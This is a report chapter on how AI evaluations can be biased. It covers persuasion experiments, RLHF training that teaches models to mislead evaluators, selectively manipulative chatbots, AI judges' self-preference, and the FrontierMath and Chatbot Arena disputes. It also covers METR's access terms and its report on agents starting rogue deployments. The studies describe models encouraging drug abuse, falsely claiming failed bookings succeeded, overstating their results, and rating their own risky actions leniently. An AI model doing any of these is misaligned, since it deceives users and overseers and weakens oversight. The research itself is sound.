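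Their alternative is to keep several companies and assign each driver to one of them. Drivers could switch companies by trading places with another driver or by paying a fee. An AI regulator might also assign evaluators but let a developer object, since an evaluator could have a conflict of interest or lack the right expertise. A fee would be a poor way to limit these objections, because a frontier developer could easily pay an amount that would deter a driver. The regulator would do better to require the developer to publish its reason, and then choose the replacement itself.

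## Experiments on AI models that persuade or mislead evaluators

A regulator can stop a developer from choosing or paying its own evaluator, but every evaluator still has to read what the model under test writes. That writing could mislead the evaluator for several reasons. Someone may have told the model to persuade, which requires only the ability to do so. Training may have given the model a tendency to mislead people without being told to. Or the model may mislead an evaluator deliberately to get a favourable verdict. Researchers have clearly demonstrated the ability in recent models and have produced the tendency in small ones. The evidence that models mislead evaluators deliberately is much weaker.

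### AI models against human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI model. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and were instructed to persuade by supplying information. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

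The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table gives the corresponding figure for each group of human persuaders and the AI models' lead over that group.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
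| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, no individual reliably outperformed the AI models.

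The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied or made things up.

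A single attempt at AISI's simulated network attack can also involve far more text than anyone could read closely, so evaluators need some way to decide which parts to check.

The effect extended to behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is somewhat reassuring about voters, but less so about evaluators, who often have to reach a verdict within days.

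AISI, one of the organisations that a persuasive model might target, funded this research and employs several of the researchers. It published the measurements, so outsiders can reanalyse the results, but it withheld most of the transcripts, partly because they could help someone train a more persuasive model.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use, since people rarely set aside a quarter of an hour for an AI model to argue with them. They built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a chatbot instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.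 The other voters used a chatbot without that instruction, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from no effect.

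The covert persuasion failed because many people never saw the message and it had little effect on those who did. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. The researchers estimated that the message shifted the views of those who saw it by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The covert remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

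Unlike everyday users, evaluators read a model's work for days when they test it. Another experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to this situation. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as the later covert campaign, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but it suggests that everyday users are protected partly because the subject seldom comes up, a protection that evaluators lack.

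But evaluators may be better than voters at noticing persuasion. Even in the covert campaign, participants became slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. Cruder attempts are easier to detect. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and this quickly became news. A red-teamer who noticed a model arguing in its own favor would probably report it, so the attempt could easily backfire.

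### From voters to expert evaluators

Neither study tested specialists judging evidence in their own field. Both measured policy opinions, on which people can reasonably differ even when they agree about the facts, and the participants had no professional reason to reach the right answer. Evaluators can often check what a model writes by running another test, and persuasion should matter less when they can. But if a model attributes its failure on a task to a fault in the set-up, a tester with two days left may have to decide whether to believe that explanation without testing it.

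There is a little evidence that knowledge helps protect people from persuasion by AI. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI models outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue, and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. But the better-informed participants were ordinary members of the public. The figures also compare AI with human persuaders, so they do not show how much knowledge protects people from persuasion in general.

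The forensic psychologists whom Murrie and colleagues studied were biased despite their expertise, although the study did not involve an AI model. Their bias was smaller on the more structured test, so people evaluating an AI model might be less biased if they settle on a scoring guide before seeing any of the model's work.

Someone who wanted to influence only a handful of evaluators could study each of them and tailor the message, though this may not make it much more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written messages changed attitudes, but that tailoring them to the individual, or letting people discuss them with the AI, had little more effect than a generic message. Those messages were political, however, and an evaluator might respond more strongly to an argument about the details of their own test.

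### How training on approval can reward misleading answers

A developer can also produce a misleading model by accident. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, begins with people rating a sample of a model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The chatbot then answers many more questions, and training strengthens the kinds of answer that the reward model scores highly. This process rewards true answers only to the extent that the raters could tell which answers were true.

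Suppose that a model is correct with probability c, and that raters approve correct answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability w. The share of answers they approve is:

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × w

Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly (c = 0.5), and raters approve 80% of its correct answers (a = 0.8) and 40% of its wrong ones (w = 0.4). Raters then approve 60% of its answers overall. Training could raise this to 70% by making the model correct three-quarters of the time, or by leaving its accuracy at 50% and making its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 60% of them. Both changes earn the same reward, and on hard questions it may be easier for the model to become more convincing than more accurate.

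*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen with real evaluators. The study recruited 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. The students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. They judged answers from each model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them.

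RLHF raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the answers more accurate. The evaluators made more mistakes on both tasks. The researchers ran the reading task twice, with reward models trained on different sets of ratings.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong judgments, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
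| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first version of the reading task, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, with each right about 42% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of five would do even worse, at 34%. On the programming task, under the same assumption, a majority of five would be right 58% of the time, down from 82% before RLHF. A panel protects well against the capture of one member, but much less well against answers that mislead every member in the same way.

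The evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they had not become careless. The trained models' false evidence was more convincing, their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their faulty programs were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem.

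The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because their evaluators usually relied on a few simple tests, and it matched the evaluators' judgments almost as well as the evaluators matched one another. The second version of the reading task is closer to what developers do, because its reward came from ordinary users' ratings of chatbots. Both tasks used small models, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gave evaluators far less time than a professional would normally have.

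Wen and colleagues also tested a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a particular trigger, but it did little better than guessing on models that had become misleading through RLHF. An evaluator using a method that works only on deliberately planted deception could therefore wrongly conclude that a model isn't misleading.

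### Selective behaviour and the question of intent

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training can teach a model to manipulate or mislead only some users, which gives evaluators fewer chances to notice than if it misled everybody. They trained small models on approval from users simulated by another AI model. In one setting, the users wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error message the user could not see. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbots were encouraging drug abuse and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

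The researchers then changed the first setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their backgrounds and encouraged them, but still gave everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the backgrounds did not describe the users as gullible.

Selective behaviour is hard to detect. A person who read 30 randomly chosen conversations would have a 55% chance of finding none that involved a targeted user. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the selective model and the original.

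Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the models' benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

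It is unclear how far this applies to outside evaluators. Developers don't normally train a model directly on AISI's or METR's verdicts, so the model has little opportunity to learn what would please either organisation. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about the paid raters used in RLHF, who are harder to target than users because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge it. The exception is a rater who reveals something about themselves while talking to the model, as red-teamers routinely do. The risk would therefore be greater if developers began using red-teamers' verdicts as a training reward.

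Williams and colleagues also examined the reasoning that one of their models wrote before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although it often showed a willingness to manipulate the user for that purpose. In rare cases, it openly expressed harmful motives. The reasoning a model writes does not necessarily reflect the process that produces its answer, so these passages may not be evidence of intent. Training may have rewarded the advice first, leaving the model to produce whatever justification fitted it. The researchers did not draw a firm conclusion.

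More recent agents can also give misleading accounts of their work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a method for training AI models as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had not seen. The best result achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the agents' write-ups overstated their results. Approval training may encourage such exaggeration, but the agents may also have overlooked flaws in their own experiments. Owen and Bye could correct for the exaggeration because they knew how much the human method had gained. An evaluator who had no such comparison and relied on an agent's summary to save time might repeat the exaggeration in a published report.

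### When the judge is an AI model

Many evaluators now use AI models to mark answers, summarise logs or watch for dangerous actions. This can also bias their results, even if nobody is trying to influence the evaluator and the model under test has done nothing misleading. The best-known problem is self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to favour its own output over other work of equal or better quality. A model can do this without recognising the work as its own.

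Epoch AI encountered self-preference when it tested models on its staff's everyday work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an early round with tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, in which the two leading models met about two-thirds of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. If Epoch had relied on the models' judgments, it might have concluded that they already outperformed its staff. But Epoch itself decided which work was better, so a preference for its own way of doing things could explain part of its disagreement with the models.

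In other studies too, an AI judge might have chosen AI-written work because it was better. According to the newsletter *AI Research Briefs*, Laurito and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4 preferred AI-written abstracts of scientific papers to human-written ones in 77% of cases, and AI-written product descriptions in 87% to 88%. Dataconomy reports that human judges who did not know who had written the texts sometimes preferred the AI versions too, but much less strongly and consistently. This suggests that GPT-4 was biased towards AI-written text, although the human judges could also have been wrong about which texts were better.

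*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews stronger evidence, from studies that controlled for the true quality of the answers. AI judges still favoured their own answers and those of other models in the same family. The reason is uncertain. Judges may favour familiar text, or they may rate a certain style highly and also write in that style. Neither explanation requires a model to intend to benefit itself.

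Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce models' self-preference as judges and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

A related bias affects models that monitor AI agents for dangerous behaviour. *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, a LessWrong post, describes experiments in which models rated the risk of actions such as software changes. They often rated the same action as less risky if the text said that they had taken it, or if it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work. The effect was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. The researchers think this is very unlikely to be deliberate collusion. The bias would still matter to an evaluator who asked an agent to assess its own conduct at the end of a test. Asking the same question in a new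 conversation, without saying who had taken the action, should remove some of the bias, though the judge might still favour a familiar style.

Collecting more data does not correct an AI judge's bias toward its own model family. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge prefers the one from its own family 60% of the time. After 200 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way, so that model's apparent lead would look statistically sound. After 2,000, the evaluator would be even more confident in the wrong result.

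Using a judge from a different developer should reduce this bias, but it would not help if AI judges favour AI-written work in general. Cost may also discourage evaluators from switching. An evaluator that receives free use of a developer's models, as METR does, has some incentive to mark with them even when assessing that developer. A more reliable check is for people to mark a random sample of the same answers. They would need enough time, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators made many mistakes with only three minutes per answer.

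Several organisations may also use the same AI judge, and their reports would then share its errors. Evaluators could make this overlap easier to spot by naming the model, version and instructions they used for marking.

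## Benchmarks and leaderboards: FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena

Laboratory studies suggest that money or persuasive writing could bias an AI evaluator, but they don't show whether developers have gained an unfair advantage from a real one. Two of the best-documented disputes over this question involve FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which members of the public vote for the better of two answers. In both cases, companies had privileges that most readers of the scores didn't know about.

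### OpenAI's commission

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch had approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical help. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

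The contract also required Epoch to get permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before it announced a new model, o3, on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when the previous best was 2.0%. Epoch revised its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not yet say that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions.

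Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems also did not know that OpenAI was funding the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that more than 60 mathematicians contributed. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most apparently believed that only Epoch would use them. Epoch's contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, so OpenAI's terms do not fully explain why they didn't know.

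The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, after critics published their findings. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the group had made mistakes and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to make that information public. It has since committed to owning its future benchmarks and giving AI companies access to them on equal terms.

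### Whether OpenAI used the answers

The dispute established that OpenAI had funded the benchmark without public disclosure, owned it and could see most of the answers, but not that it had trained o3 on them. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to, though outsiders had no way to check. A developer could keep such a promise and still run each new version of its model on the problems, then adopt whichever changes raised the score. OpenAI's rivals could not do this because they did not have the problems.

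The scores are weak evidence either way. A model that had memorised the answers should have scored far above the 25% OpenAI reported. Epoch measured only about 10% when it tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, but OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

Epoch now runs its own tests and reports scores on problems it has not published. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, a second version of the benchmark, from June 2026, has 338 problems, of which only 12 are public. However, OpenAI may have access to unpublished problems. According to a note in Epoch's data from January 2026, republished by Our World in Data, OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark. Epoch acknowledges that this has "diminished confidence" in the results for OpenAI's models.

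OpenAI also remains a client of Epoch AI, which lists two projects for it in 2026: an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a companion set of unsolved problems. Epoch also lists an evaluation of Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. Unlike in 2024, readers can now find these relationships and take them into account, but Epoch still earns money from companies whose models it scores.

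### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, now called simply Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players who have not all met one another. If S_A and S_B are the scores of models A and B, the chance that a visitor prefers A's answer is:

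P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%. Small differences in score therefore matter very little to a user, even when they determine which model ranks first.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena keep asking new questions, so a developer cannot memorise the test. In principle, this should make Arena harder to game than a fixed benchmark.

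### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers had entered several unreleased versions of a model anonymously and published only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, Google had ten in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

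As with ratings shopping, picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. The researchers entered two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, and a developer that publishes only the higher score takes advantage of that chance. Two versions of a larger model, which had done well on different tests, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

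The contests also give developers a valuable sample of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. The shares were uneven partly because Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

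Access to old questions helps because some of them recur, and 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word the following month. To estimate how much the data helped, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena questions | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
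|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate in a test scored by an AI judge, but did not improve its general knowledge. This suggests that a developer can climb the leaderboard by learning its visitors' habits, although the AI judge's verdicts are only a rough guide to how people would have voted.

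Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and their co-authors include researchers at Princeton, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Cohere would benefit from most of the changes they recommend.

### The Llama 4 episode

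In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Meta had used an experimental version, customised to please human voters, that differed from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the public version to the leaderboard and updated its policies.

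People became suspicious because they could try the public model, and many found it worse than its rank suggested. Readers have no such check on an evaluation of, say, whether a model could help make a biological weapon. If a developer gave the evaluator a specially adapted version for that test, people might never find out.

### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena disputed much of what Singh and colleagues wrote. They had called private testing an unstated policy, but Arena pointed out that it had published its rules in March 2024. Those rules, from LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, did say that developers could test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them. But Arena also promised to say explicitly in future that developers could test several versions, which suggests the earlier wording had not made this clear.

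Arena also objected to the claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. With open-weight models included, the estimate by Singh and colleagues rises to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

They disagree more seriously about how much private testing inflates a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two incompatible estimates from the same simulation: a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing 20. Arena objects in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depends entirely on how widely the researchers assumed the versions' scores would vary. Arena ran its own simulation of identical versions, starting from real votes. A developer that tested 50 of them gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrank towards zero as new votes came in.

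Arena's estimate of the benefit from luck is more convincing because it reflects the number of votes that models actually receive. But even an 11-point gain could move a model up a place or two, since four models scored between two identical copies that were 17 points apart.

Luck accounts for only part of the benefit. Arena argues that any gain larger than luck would produce must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's purpose. This is reasonable if the version visitors prefer is also the most useful one. With Llama 4 it apparently was not, and more votes would not have corrected the error, because new visitors would probably have had the same tastes. Willison adds that Arena's first public reply ignored the main problem, which was that vendors could still test dozens of models, publish the best score and quietly withdraw the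 rest.

The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with Arena's rules as of October 2026, which are set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Arena gives private results only to the developer, which can withdraw a model |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers may test several versions, with no stated number |
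| Remove proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are still uncertain | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every model removed | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from the contests |

If a score includes votes cast before the model's release, Arena now labels it preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its official release must also confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. These rules should make another substitution like Llama 4's less likely, but they still don't reveal how many attempts a developer made to get a high score.

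### How few votes can change the leader

The model in first place gets the most publicity, and a few votes can decide which model that is. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes whose removal would most change a ranking. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the scores exactly. Removing 0.003% of the votes, equivalent to one or two in a set of 50,000, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena.

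This is a worst case, and removing one or two votes at random would hardly ever matter. The result means that the leading models were practically level, so calling one of them the best was a mistake. It doesn't mean that anybody cheated. Rankings from MT-bench, which used expert judges and carefully written questions, were notably more robust. Replacing human voters with AI judges made no consistent difference.

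Someone could also add votes to manipulate the rankings. Min and colleagues, in a 2025 study cited by Huang and colleagues, found that a few hundred injected votes could change the top rankings. A company or an AI agent might therefore be able to influence a leaderboard without persuading anyone who runs it. Maintainers can make this manipulation less useful by screening for suspicious voting and by reporting a range of possible ranks, so that models with very similar scores appear tied.

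### Selling evaluations to the companies on the leaderboard

Arena became a company in April 2025 and now sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. The Next Web (2026) reported that its annualised revenue rose from $30 million in January to $100 million by June 2026. In October investors put another $200 million into the company at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

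OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely mention Arena rankings when they launch models, so some of Arena's customers have a strong interest in how it ranks them. Credit-rating agencies were in a similar position, and their grades rose when borrowers began paying for them. There is no evidence that Arena has favoured a paying customer, and favouritism is harder because the public casts the votes and Arena publishes its ranking software and some of its data for outsiders to check. But Arena still decides how often each model appears and when to retire it, and Singh and colleagues found that such decisions affect both the rankings and the amount of data a developer receives.

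In October 2026, Arena launched an Alignment Index. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), it measures how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, make false attributions or deceptively claim to have completed a task. Bias in this index would matter more than bias in a chatbot ranking, which mainly misleads customers, because it could also mislead regulators about safety.

### Holdout sets as a defence

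A holdout set is a group of test questions that the evaluator keeps secret from the developers whose models it will score. Keeping questions secret would not have changed OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath or stopped developers from choosing which Arena scores to publish.

Epoch prepared a holdout set of 50 FrontierMath problems to test OpenAI's models and others independently. OpenAI would own these problems too and receive the questions, but not the solutions. OpenAI could still have paid mathematicians to solve them, though this would have been slow and hard to hide.

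Epoch could look for cheating by comparing a model's score on the 50 held-out problems with its score on the other 250. But if a model that gained nothing from its developer's access solves 25% of the 250, its score on the 50 could fall anywhere between about 12% and 38% by chance. The comparison would expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but would probably miss one that had gained only a few points from its developer's access.

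Holdouts also become less secret with use. When an evaluator tests a model over the internet, the questions pass through the developer's computers, and the developer could save them unless it had agreed not to. Evaluators then need new questions, which become more expensive to write as models improve. They can instead use problems that nobody has solved, so that developers have no answers to train on. Epoch does this in its companion set, where specialist mathematicians and purpose-built software check any proposed solution. However, such problems can only compare models that are able to solve some of them.

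Secret questions may also test different abilities from the public ones. Dave and colleagues explored this in their simulated market, where six developers, an evaluator, the press, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers interact over 40 monthly rounds. Each developer's model has six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus random error. Customer satisfaction is also a weighted sum of them, with weights that reflect what customers need. The gap for each benchmark is its score minus the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matches best.

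The researchers ran the market with 13 public benchmarks and again with private versions that weighted the abilities somewhat differently. In runs where AI models made decisions for the developers, regulator and funders, keeping the benchmarks private narrowed the gap on ten and widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. When decisions followed fixed rules instead, the gap narrowed on nine.

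A simplified example shows how the gap between a model's score and its usefulness can widen. Suppose a model rates 0.5 for knowledge and 0.7 for reasoning. On a public clinical benchmark that gives knowledge 80% of the weight and reasoning 20%, it would score 0.54. If the private questions gave knowledge 60% and reasoning 40%, it would score 0.58. The model would be no more useful to a doctor, so the gap would grow by 0.04. In the simulation, developers had invested heavily in reasoning because most benchmarks rewarded it, and their scores rose on the private clinical questions because those gave reasoning more weight.

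This consistent pattern disappeared when the private questions kept the same weights as the public ones. The change in what the questions tested was therefore important, while secrecy alone had little effect.

The result is only a hypothesis about real benchmarks. Dave and colleagues chose the benchmarks' weights and the direction in which the private versions would differ, and those choices largely determine which gaps widen. When they started the market with a different set of benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the runs with fixed rules. They also defined customer satisfaction themselves instead of measuring it, and did not test whether any real benchmark's private version differs from its public one in this way. A benchmark maintainer could test this by giving both sets of questions to models trained before either set existed. If the models ranked differently on the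 private questions, the two sets would probably be testing different abilities.

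## What evaluators report about working with AI companies

Benchmark maintainers can score most models without the developer's help. But evaluators who want to judge how safely a company trains its models and uses them internally need unreleased models, internal records and conversations with staff, which only the company can provide. Companies have mostly provided these voluntarily, under contracts that also govern what the evaluator may publish.

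METR is the best-documented case because it regularly describes the terms it has accepted. It is an interested party, but it had little reason to invent its admissions that companies influenced its reports, so those admissions deserve more weight than its assurances of independence.

### Permission to publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. A tester could publish research from the work only if the purpose was non-commercial, the text disclosed no confidential information, and OpenAI had reviewed and approved it in writing. Confidential information included the output of unreleased models, any work the tester produced with them, and the terms of the contract. A tester bound by all these clauses would need OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI had the power to approve its report.

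OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular all published work on its models after such reviews. But the approval clause lists no grounds for refusal. A tester who knows the company will read the draft may also leave out a criticism before anyone objects to it. Readers cannot tell from the published report whether unfavorable findings were left out.

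OpenAI offered all its testers compensation, either as direct payment or as free or subsidised use of its models. It said that payment never depended on the result, and that some testers declined it.

### The pilot with four companies

METR obtained better terms for a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without any human's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning those models write before they answer. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could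 not have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

The companies had no right to approve this report, though earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments. But METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it described several weaknesses.

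The most serious limitation was that any company could withdraw, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell the public. METR wrote a private report for each company before this approval, so a company could apparently read its findings and then leave. Suppose that one company in five has a serious problem, and half of those companies withdraw. Only one in nine of the remaining companies will have a serious problem, so readers will think the industry is safer than it is.

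There is no sign that a company left METR's pilot this way, but the terms would have hidden such an exit. The exit option may still have been worth offering. Some companies might have refused to take part without it, and a report on four willing companies is probably better than none.

The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgment. It did not tell readers about the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and says its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced this choice.

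METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims. It says these were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it stands by its conclusions. An editor with no ties to the companies might have cut the same claims. The danger is that an evaluator will cut weak criticisms but keep equally weak compliments. Suppose a draft contains ten minor criticisms and ten minor compliments, all equally uncertain, and the evaluator cuts five of the criticisms to avoid an argument. Readers will then see two compliments for every criticism, even if everything left is true.

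METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This probably hurt readers more than the missing criticisms did. A regulator deciding which of the four to inspect first would want to know whose safeguards were weakest, and hardly anyone besides METR had inside access to all four.

METR's account is unusually direct evidence that an evaluator's need for access affects what it publishes. METR says the effects were small, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing what it left out.

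### Evidence withheld from the public

METR's terms still varied from project to project. In September 2026 it published a short evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, then an unreleased Anthropic model. METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text, which Anthropic printed in its system card. METR had access to the model for ten working days and ran a few tests of its own, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. In an evaluation like this, a company has influence through the information it supplies, even if it doesn't edit the text.

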